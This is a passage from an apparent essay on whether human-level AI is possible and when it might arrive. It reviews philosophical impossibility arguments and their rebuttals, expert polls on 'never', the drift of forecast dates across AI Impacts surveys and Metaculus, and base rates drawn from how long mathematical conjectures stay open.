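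The weakest step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that it is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that as well as a person can. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician also has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. A mathematician may well know that a short list of axioms is consistent, but nobody could check a program as complicated as a brain. Because people contradict themselves, a program equivalent to a person might not be consistent at all. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so what matters is what they can establish in principle. Few logicians have accepted this answer.

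Penrose's argument also requires new physics, because if the brain does something no computer can do, some physical process in it must be impossible to simulate. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum effects in microtubules, the protein tubes that Duch doubted play any part in computation. Even if they were right, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same process, so the argument would rule out minds that run on computers but not every artificial mind.

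The Gödel argument also concerns an ability that human-level AI does not need. Such an AI has to do what people do, and no person has ever identified the Gödel sentence of a system as complicated as their own brain.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers can't reproduce human skill, because they work by following explicit rules and skilled people do not. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver consults no rule and usually couldn't state one. Writing the rules down afterward doesn't help much, because each one needs further rules about when it applies. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress through common sense, which they acquire by having bodies and living among other people.

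Much of Dreyfus's criticism was correct. Programs with hand-written rules made slow progress on vision and speech, and Moravec agreed that copying only conscious reasoning had been a mistake. But Dreyfus's conclusion doesn't follow for programs that learn. A neural network can learn to recognize faces without anyone writing rules for the task, and often nobody could state such rules.

The computer still follows rules when it multiplies and adds. Turing addressed this in 1950 by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behavior, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. A skilled driver may follow no rules of conduct when changing gear, but the driver's neurons still obey the laws of chemistry.

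Dreyfus later accepted that his argument about written rules does not apply to neural networks. In a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he doubted instead that a network without a human body and human needs would generalize from its experience as people do. This doubt concerns how to build human-level AI, and a robot that learns by acting in the world might resolve it.

Some AI researchers share the doubt but not his conclusion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 senior researchers on the future of the field. In its chapter on AI with a physical body, AAAI (2025) holds that an agent acting in the real world needs common sense that "can only come from interaction", but finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building such agents with human-level performance.

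### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have made a newer argument, which applies to learned programs as well as hand-written ones. They first based it on conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that no mathematical model can capture what happens in human dialogue, so no program can implement one. Since AGI would have to be able to hold a conversation like a person, there can be no AGI. The version by Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, covers intelligence as a whole:

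1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, whose behavior depends on its history and surroundings and never settles into a fixed pattern.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing one or by training one.
4. Therefore no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

To support the claim about models, they use ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss leave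 him with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, a loss of about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical gambler has about half a percent of his money left.

Machine learning similarly relies on later situations coming from the same distribution as the training and test examples, meaning that the same kinds of situation turn up equally often. Otherwise, good results on those examples may not carry over to later use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from outside any distribution that a developer could have sampled, so a model's past performance is no guarantee of its future performance.

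Landgrebe and Smith consider two replies to their argument. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They answer, correctly, that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and training might never find it. The second relies on a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain if the brain is a physical system. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is entirely physical, but object that Deutsch's principle is unproven and that using it would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

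This answer makes their claim weaker than it first appears. They say their position is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. If a computer could do that given the right data, human-level AI is possible in principle, and the obstacle is that nobody can get the data. Their case therefore depends on whether people can obtain an adequate model.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that a system can't be modeled. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say real complex systems differ from the gamble because they lack its regularity. If so, their conclusion depends on human behavior having too few recurring patterns to learn from, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't establish that.

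The human brain is an even harder case for them. They write that it can respond suitably to such unpredictable processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. But a brain has only its own past and its evolutionary history to draw on, and it doesn't contain a complete model of the world. So a physical system can evidently cope with new situations without the kind of model they consider unobtainable, and they haven't shown why an artificial system couldn't do the same.

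An AI also doesn't have to reproduce any particular mind. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a computer's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part. The comparison suits predicting what one person will say next week, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. They also argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, but that argument, like Searle's, is not about performance.

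### A proof about learning from examples

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation and that a computer could therefore do it in principle. They claim to have proved that creating such a computer by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time every possible method needs grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. Like most results of this kind, theirs relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

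Dr. Ingenia is an imaginary engineer with unlimited access to perfect data. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program below a certain length that chooses human-like behavior. The program needs to do only slightly better than chance, and the method needs to find such a program only some of the time.

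The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a supply of examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The argument is then:

1. Suppose that an efficient method for learning human-like behavior exists.
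2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, and test the program it produces on new examples.
3. If the program does better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, almost certainly none does.
4. The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, so no such method exists.

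van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They add that developers can't escape by building one ability at a time. If they could model the separate abilities efficiently and also put them together efficiently, they would have solved the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof at the step where the learning method receives the puzzle's examples. The method is supposed to learn from human behavior, but the puzzle can contain any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones unlike anything people do. A method could therefore learn human behavior well and still fail on the puzzle, and the proof would then reach no contradiction. The proof works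 if the method has to learn from every possible source of data, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

To make the problem obvious, Guerzhoy replaced human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The unchanged proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet programs have learned to do so successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

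The proof leaves out the structure of human behavior. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of the world also have regularities. A learning method can use this structure if it starts with suitable assumptions, called inductive biases. Image classifiers improved greatly once researchers used networks whose design suited natural images. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general, when that puzzle may have features that make it easy.

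A defender could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behavior that no method can learn. For example, people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble information so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy doubts this would help. People usually need pen and paper for such work, and a method might learn from the written steps. If the data left out the steps, or a secret key, the learning task would be impossible but of little interest. It also isn't clear that people can carry out every algorithm.

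Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable, only that nobody has proved the opposite. Children are some evidence that it is learnable, since they learn to behave like people from a few years of examples. But they start with a brain shaped by evolution, and engineers would have to find some substitute for that inductive bias. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is.

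### What test results can refute

An AI that passes a test disproves the claim that no computer can pass it. In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. He objected that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting the future. By 1997 at the latest, chess programs had disproved the claim that chess requires human intuition. But they won largely by searching through moves, so their success did not show whether computers could acquire other human skills.

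Conversation is a more relevant test, because Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 argument relies on the premise that no program can emulate human dialogue. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as a human character, the judges chose it 73 percent of the time. This refutes the premise for short conversations with strangers, but not for a friendship or a long negotiation.

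Landgrebe and Smith reply that good scores are often weaker evidence than they seem. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top systems scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the solutions had been in their training data. Leading models scored only about 23 percent on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released. That test includes code that was never public, but its problems are also longer and harder.

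In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests make a model look worse than it is, while memorized solutions make it look better. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact scores, but it gives little reason to think that the true ability is always lower.

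Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that compromised benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with text sequences absent from their training. Taken literally, this prediction is already wrong, because they report in the same essay that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to exclude familiar material.

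A proof that human-level AI is impossible in principle is much harder to test. Lucas and Penrose didn't name an exam that a computer would fail, so no result short of human-level AI can show that they were wrong. Critics have to find a mistake in the reasoning, as Putnam and Turing tried to do. The same is true of the theorem about learning. van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which lets them dismiss almost any good result. An AI that fails a test doesn't confirm any of these arguments either, since it may just lack training or computing power.

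### How many people say never

Only a few polls of AI researchers have offered "never" as an answer, and their questions were about different things. The newest is the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in 2026. Oren Etzioni, who then directed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AAAI's fellows for *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). Müller and Bostrom included "never" as an option in their survey of 2012 and 2013. The oldest poll, described in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, took place at a conference in 2006.

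| Poll | Respondents | What they thought would never happen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, reported 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Anyone building AGI | 3.9% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Superintelligence | 25% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, mostly AI researchers | The chance of HLMI reaching 10% | 1.2% |
| | | The chance of HLMI reaching 50% | 4.1% |
| | | The chance of HLMI reaching 90% | 16.5% |
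| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown number of participants | Computers simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |

The questions and samples differ too much for these numbers to show a decline from 41 percent to 4 percent in twenty years. In the 2006 poll, another 41 percent gave an answer of more than 50 years. According to AI Impacts, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser warned that many of the respondents were probably college students, and that some may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. If so, those respondents may have agreed with Searle about minds without doubting that computers could match human performance.

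Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", so someone could answer "never" and still expect AI to match people. Of the 193 fellows he contacted, only 80 replied. Among them, 25 percent said never, 67.5 percent said superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years.

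Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much the share of people who answer "never" depends on the wording. Respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, or answered "never". Someone who answered "never" for 90 percent meant only that the chance would never get that high. The answer closest to calling HLMI impossible was "never" for 10 percent, which two of the 170 respondents chose.

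### Doubts about today's methods

AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 76 percent of them thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of those surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about 20 percent were students. People sometimes cite the 76 percent figure as evidence that experts have given up on human-level AI, but it concerns only the scaling of current approaches.

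The question was about a method, so the 76 percent may include both researchers who think AGI is impossible and researchers who expect a new idea to produce it within ten years. Another question in the survey was how much symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and logical rules, human-level reasoning would require. AAAI reports that 61.8 percent said at least half, which suggests that many respondents had an alternative method in mind. It makes little sense for someone who thinks no machine can have human-level reasoning to name its ingredients.

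News reports made the result sound more final. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The article describes other ways forward, including models that spend more computation on each answer, but a reader who saw only the headline might take "dead end" to mean the end of the search for human-level AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also narrowed the finding to systems that predict the next word.

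Barfield (2025) reported the survey in the *Fortune* article *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, alongside an interview with the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting. Kersting said that it would take "a long time, if ever" for computers to match human intelligence. That was his own opinion, and the survey had no question about it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected only the idea of reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

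The 76 percent may also be a share of only some of the 475 respondents, although Live Science and Brookings both describe it as a share of them all. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. According to AAAI, slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body. Those who chose to answer questions about AGI may have had stronger views about it than the rest.

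A prediction that AGI won't arrive by a certain date can be misread as a prediction that it never will. In the fall of 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked 231 experts and analysts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that somebody had achieved AGI. 49 percent called it unlikely and 45 percent called it likely. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 would have been among the 49 percent.

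## Whether human-level AI is always forecast twenty years ahead

Some people who accept that human-level AI is possible still distrust every date for it. They suspect that forecasters always put it about twenty years away, just as people joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander calls the AI version Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts tended to put such AI about thirty years ahead. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody asks which current research will produce the AI, but close enough that it doesn't seem to require a miracle. If forecasters choose dates this way, the dates reflect how hard the problem feels and are almost no evidence of when someone will solve it.

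### Ninety-five published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in published predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

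Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people had predicted only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he left their dates unchanged, because the list contained about as many of each. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, because they could mean a deadline of thirty years or a range whose midpoint is fifteen.

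The most common horizon was 16 to 25 years, which Armstrong and Sotala counted in 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 percent. One explanation they discuss is that a date twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, and the forecaster's career will probably be over before anyone can check the prediction.

Predictions of human-level AI do cluster around twenty years ahead, but "always twenty years" exaggerates the pattern. Nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that cluster, seven were for dates after 2100, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

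Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same horizons as the rest. They took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the failed group was bound to leave out long horizons. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was 42 years or less. Correct and incorrect predictions can also both be made twenty years ahead, so similar horizons don't show similar errors.

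### The mistake about experts

The same paper claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. It counted 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year range. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim.

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed. Their public data recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority", but not whether the person was an expert. The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert, when it described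 how the forecaster had justified the prediction.

As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a layperson who relied on an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for one prediction but not for another. These duplicates made up only a little over 10 percent of the data, but they show that the two groups had little to do with expertise.

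Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw that every group except the last tended to predict 10 to 25 years. But the groups clearly differ, and people outside the field were the most pessimistic. These differences remove the evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive. They don't show that researchers know more, because nobody can yet check most of the predicted dates.

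### Who publishes a date

AGI researchers may predict early dates because they know the subject best, but people who already expect AGI soon are probably also more likely to choose to work on it. A similar selection effect applies to the whole database, because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 researchers expect AI in 20 years and 900 expect it in 60. If 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second publish their predictions, 20 of the 29 published predictions, more than two thirds, will express the view of a tenth of the field.

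Public predictions of human-level AI in the 1970s seem to have been more optimistic than most computer scientists' views. The few known public predictions from before 1980 named dates that have since passed, which gave AI researchers of that period a reputation for wild optimism. But Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people as made those predictions, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, more than forty years later.

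Armstrong and Sotala counted Michie's whole survey as a single prediction in their database, giving it the same weight as one person's guess in a magazine. The database has so few early predictions that this choice strongly affects what it seems to show about the period. Grace and Paul Christiano later cleaned the data by removing duplicates and predictions that seemed to have been recorded only because they were early. They also left out Michie's survey so that the list contained only public statements.

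### Predictions and lifespans

Some people also suspect that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly proposed this as the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau, whose ideas had influenced him. If it were true, older forecasters would expect a shorter wait. A 30-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years, and a 70-year-old in about ten or fifteen.

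Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's remaining lifespan. Twelve of these, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen in the same window, so the data give the idea very little support.

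A looser version of the claim is only that forecasters expect to live to see AI. This is harder to use as evidence of wishful thinking, because a forecast of twenty years puts AI within the expected lifetime of almost anyone under sixty, whatever the forecaster's reasons.

### A test for repeated forecasts

The published predictions mostly come from different people, so they can't show whether anyone's date keeps receding. Repeated forecasts of the same target can. The test compares how far the predicted date has moved with how much time has passed:

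drift = (later predicted date − earlier predicted date) ÷ years between the two forecasts

The drift is 1 if forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away, and 0 if the predicted date stays the same. If the predicted date gets earlier, the drift is negative. This usually means that progress was faster than forecasters expected, though they may also have changed their minds for other reasons, or the later forecasts may come from different people.

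A drift of 1 doesn't prove bad forecasting. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year will keep putting the even-odds date twenty years ahead until it arrives. But they should eventually doubt that estimate, because it implies only a one in eight chance of still waiting after sixty years.

The table applies the test to forecasts of the year by which the target has a 50% chance of existing. The surveys come from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers almost identical questions in four rounds. The year of each forecast is in parentheses.

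| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Horizon in years | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys, all tasks | 2061 (2016) | 2059 (2022) | 45, then 37 | −0.3 |
| | 2059 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 37, then 24 | −10 |
| | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (2024) | 24, then 18 | −4 |
| Surveys, all occupations | 2138 (2016) | 2164 (2022) | 122, then 142 | +4 |
| | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | 142, then 93 | −41 |
| | 2116 (2023) | 2098 (2024) | 93, then 74 | −15 |
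| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) | 30, then 18 | −5 |
| Metaculus, two questions | About 2040 (2020) | About 2030 (2022) | 20, then 8 | −5 |
| | About 2030 (2022) | 2028 and 2032 (2026) | 8, then 2 and 6 | About 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | 2050 (2026) | 24 | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project, forecasters | None | 2030 (2026) | 4 | Unknown |

Moravec's predicted date for cheap hardware matching the human brain also moved during his career, but mainly because he changed the budget he assumed, so it isn't a fair test of whether forecasts stay a fixed number of years ahead.

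### What the surveys show

The forecasts for all tasks don't fit a fixed horizon. In 2016, researchers put human-level AI 45 years away. The December 2024 round gave 2042, whereas the same horizon would have given 2069.

Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the move to 2047 reflected real progress or the old habit of placing AI 15 to 25 years away. The medians of the last two rounds, 24 and 18 years ahead, fall within that range. But the habit can't explain why they moved into it, because researchers who habitually said "twenty years" would have said 2036 in 2016. Habit would become a more plausible explanation if the median stayed 18 years ahead in future rounds.

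Changes in who answered could explain part of the movement in the forecasts. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The largest jump came in 2023, when, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers expanded the survey from researchers who had published at two venues to those who had published at six. The next round used the same six venues and its forecast was still five years earlier, so the wider sample can't explain all of the movement.

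AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that newest round, which also has weaknesses. According to Portfolio, the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, down from 15 percent the year before. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected human-level AI earlier. Correcting for that would make the median even earlier.

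The answers about occupations are much less stable. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later, while the date for automating every task moved two years earlier. It is hard to think of anything in AI research that could have moved the two dates in opposite directions, so some of the change is probably noise. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey round since.

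### Metaculus and individual forecasters

Metaculus is a website that scores people's forecasts of future events and gives more weight to users with good records. Each of its two most popular AI questions concerns "general AI" that can pass a set of tests. The easier tests include a college entrance exam and video games, and the harder ones include expert-level questions in any subject and assembling a Lego set. Both questions also require a Turing test.

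Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus users' forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The users did better than the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. They therefore know something about AI, but their smaller lead there means that either AI is harder to predict or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

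Their dates for general AI have been erratic. According to Alexander, their forecast on the easier question started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. In April 2022 it fell even further, after Google published results for its language model PaLM. Those results mainly confirmed that larger training runs still produced better models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public far more but hardly changed the forecast.

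Since 2022, however, the dates have stayed roughly the same. They were in the late 2020s or early 2030s then, and in late July 2026 Metaculus listed August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The forecast horizon therefore shrank by about four years, whereas Platt's Law would have moved the dates four years later.

Metaculus forecasts moved to later dates between August 2025 and July 2026, although the survey medians had moved to earlier ones. The two changes don't conflict, because researchers answered the newest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before the Metaculus forecasts changed. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but it doesn't show what researchers thought of the progress in between.

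Opinion changed quickly during those months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls making a video about why experts' forecasts had grown longer during 2025. By the time he published it, many people had changed their minds again. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take another decade to work. Two months later, he described new coding agents as an earthquake for his profession.

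Wiblin admits that moods about AI have often moved "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". The index of AI performance that he trusts most had been rising faster since September 2024, including the months when forecasters were becoming more pessimistic. The longer timelines they gave in 2025, and the enthusiasm that followed, are therefore weak evidence about whether progress slowed or accelerated.

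The other forecasts in the table give only one date each, so they can't yet show any drift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will answer questions for three years. Because the panel follows the same people, it should eventually give a cleaner test of drift than surveys whose respondents change.

Forecasters in 2026 don't share a single time horizon, but most of the other recent forecasts are shorter than twenty years. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. In 2023 he thought that AI able to do anything people can do would probably arrive in 10 to 40 years, or between 2033 and 2063. He now requires AI to do only 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, so part of the shift to earlier dates comes from the looser definition. In a small Cybernews poll reported by Playtech,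 24.3 percent of researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. About two thirds of the sample thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

### Why wording changes the date by decades

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to versions of a question, so the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations can't come from a difference between the two groups of people, apart from chance. The gap has been large in every round, at 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

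Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion until someone asked. Many had spent their careers on a computer vision program or a robot arm and might never have considered when machines would do everything. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People who make up an answer on the spot are swayed by whatever the question brings to mind, such as the surgeons and truck drivers in the version about occupations.

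Forecasts can also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. The surveys ask some people for the year by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. In 2016, the first group gave AI a 50 percent chance of matching people at one image-recognition task by 2020, while the second group gave it the same chance by 2026. If both groups held the same beliefs, the second group should have given a chance well above 50 percent.

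The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording. It had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress, rather than what they expected to happen. It revised its report after a blogger called titotal explained the error.

A survey's forecast can depend as much on how the answers are combined as on the question. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean up, and no answer could be early enough to balance them.

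Changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates themselves, because the same wording should distort each round in a similar way. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

### How forecasts of milestones turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. In 2023, Alexander checked which of them AI had reached. The 2016 respondents had done surprisingly well. He counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did. Only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been almost sure it would do by then.

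The 2022 respondents did much worse, even though they had six more years of evidence. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they predicted and none arrived later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so soon. Some had happened before the survey. The AI Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents did not expect AI to play that well until 2027.

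Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already happened, and so misread those questions. But this can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended, which they had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

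Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is a drift of 0.5, halfway between a fixed date (0) and a fixed horizon (1). This may be because respondents in both surveys put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years away, and hard ones about fifty. In 2016 those distances happened to be about right for many tasks. By 2022 AI was much closer to doing the medium tasks, but respondents still put them five to ten years away.

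Mathematics is an exception, because the forecast dates moved a long way in both directions. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. In 2022, they expected it by 2037. In 2023, they expected it by 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Wiblin's evidence from 2026 includes an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. If that result meets the survey's standard, it came about 19 years earlier than researchers predicted in 2023.

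## How long hard research problems have taken

Because survey answers can shift by decades with the wording, some forecasters first set aside how AI works and look at how long comparable problems took to solve. This approach, called the outside view, gives a base rate that they can then adjust using evidence about AI itself. It needs a reference class, a set of past problems that resemble the new one. Mathematics has some of the best records, because mathematicians usually know when a problem was posed and solved.

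### A survival curve for conjectures

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but nobody has yet proved or disproved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes an AI Impacts study of notable conjectures. In 2014 the researchers listed those they found on Wikipedia, with the dates each was proposed and resolved. They updated the list in 2020.

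AI Impacts estimated how long conjectures stay open using a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts unresolved conjectures as well as resolved ones. Leaving out the unresolved ones would make the wait look too short. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes all the conjectures that stayed open at least that long and finds the fraction that remained open afterward. Multiplying the fractions for all ages up to a given number of years gives the share still open after that time. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures remain open after 117 years and a quarter after 234.

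On an exponential curve, a problem's age makes no difference to its prospects. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is always

1 − 2^(−10/117) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent, whether the conjecture is one year old or two hundred. This is surprising, since one would expect people to solve the easy problems first and leave the hard ones. The growing number of mathematicians may have made up for the difference.

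AI research began in 1956 at a workshop at Dartmouth College. If human-level AI were a typical conjecture from that year, it would have had a 66 percent chance of still being open in 2026, so seventy years without success would be unremarkable.

Bergal notes that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the typical wait in the sample look too short. But conjectures may also become famous because they are unusually hard, which would make it look too long. The far end of the curve depends on very few cases. Building a machine that can do nearly everything a person can is also a different kind of task from proving a single conjecture.

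### Laplace's rule

Tom Davidson, whose later model of AI progress Crox updated, developed a more general method for Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

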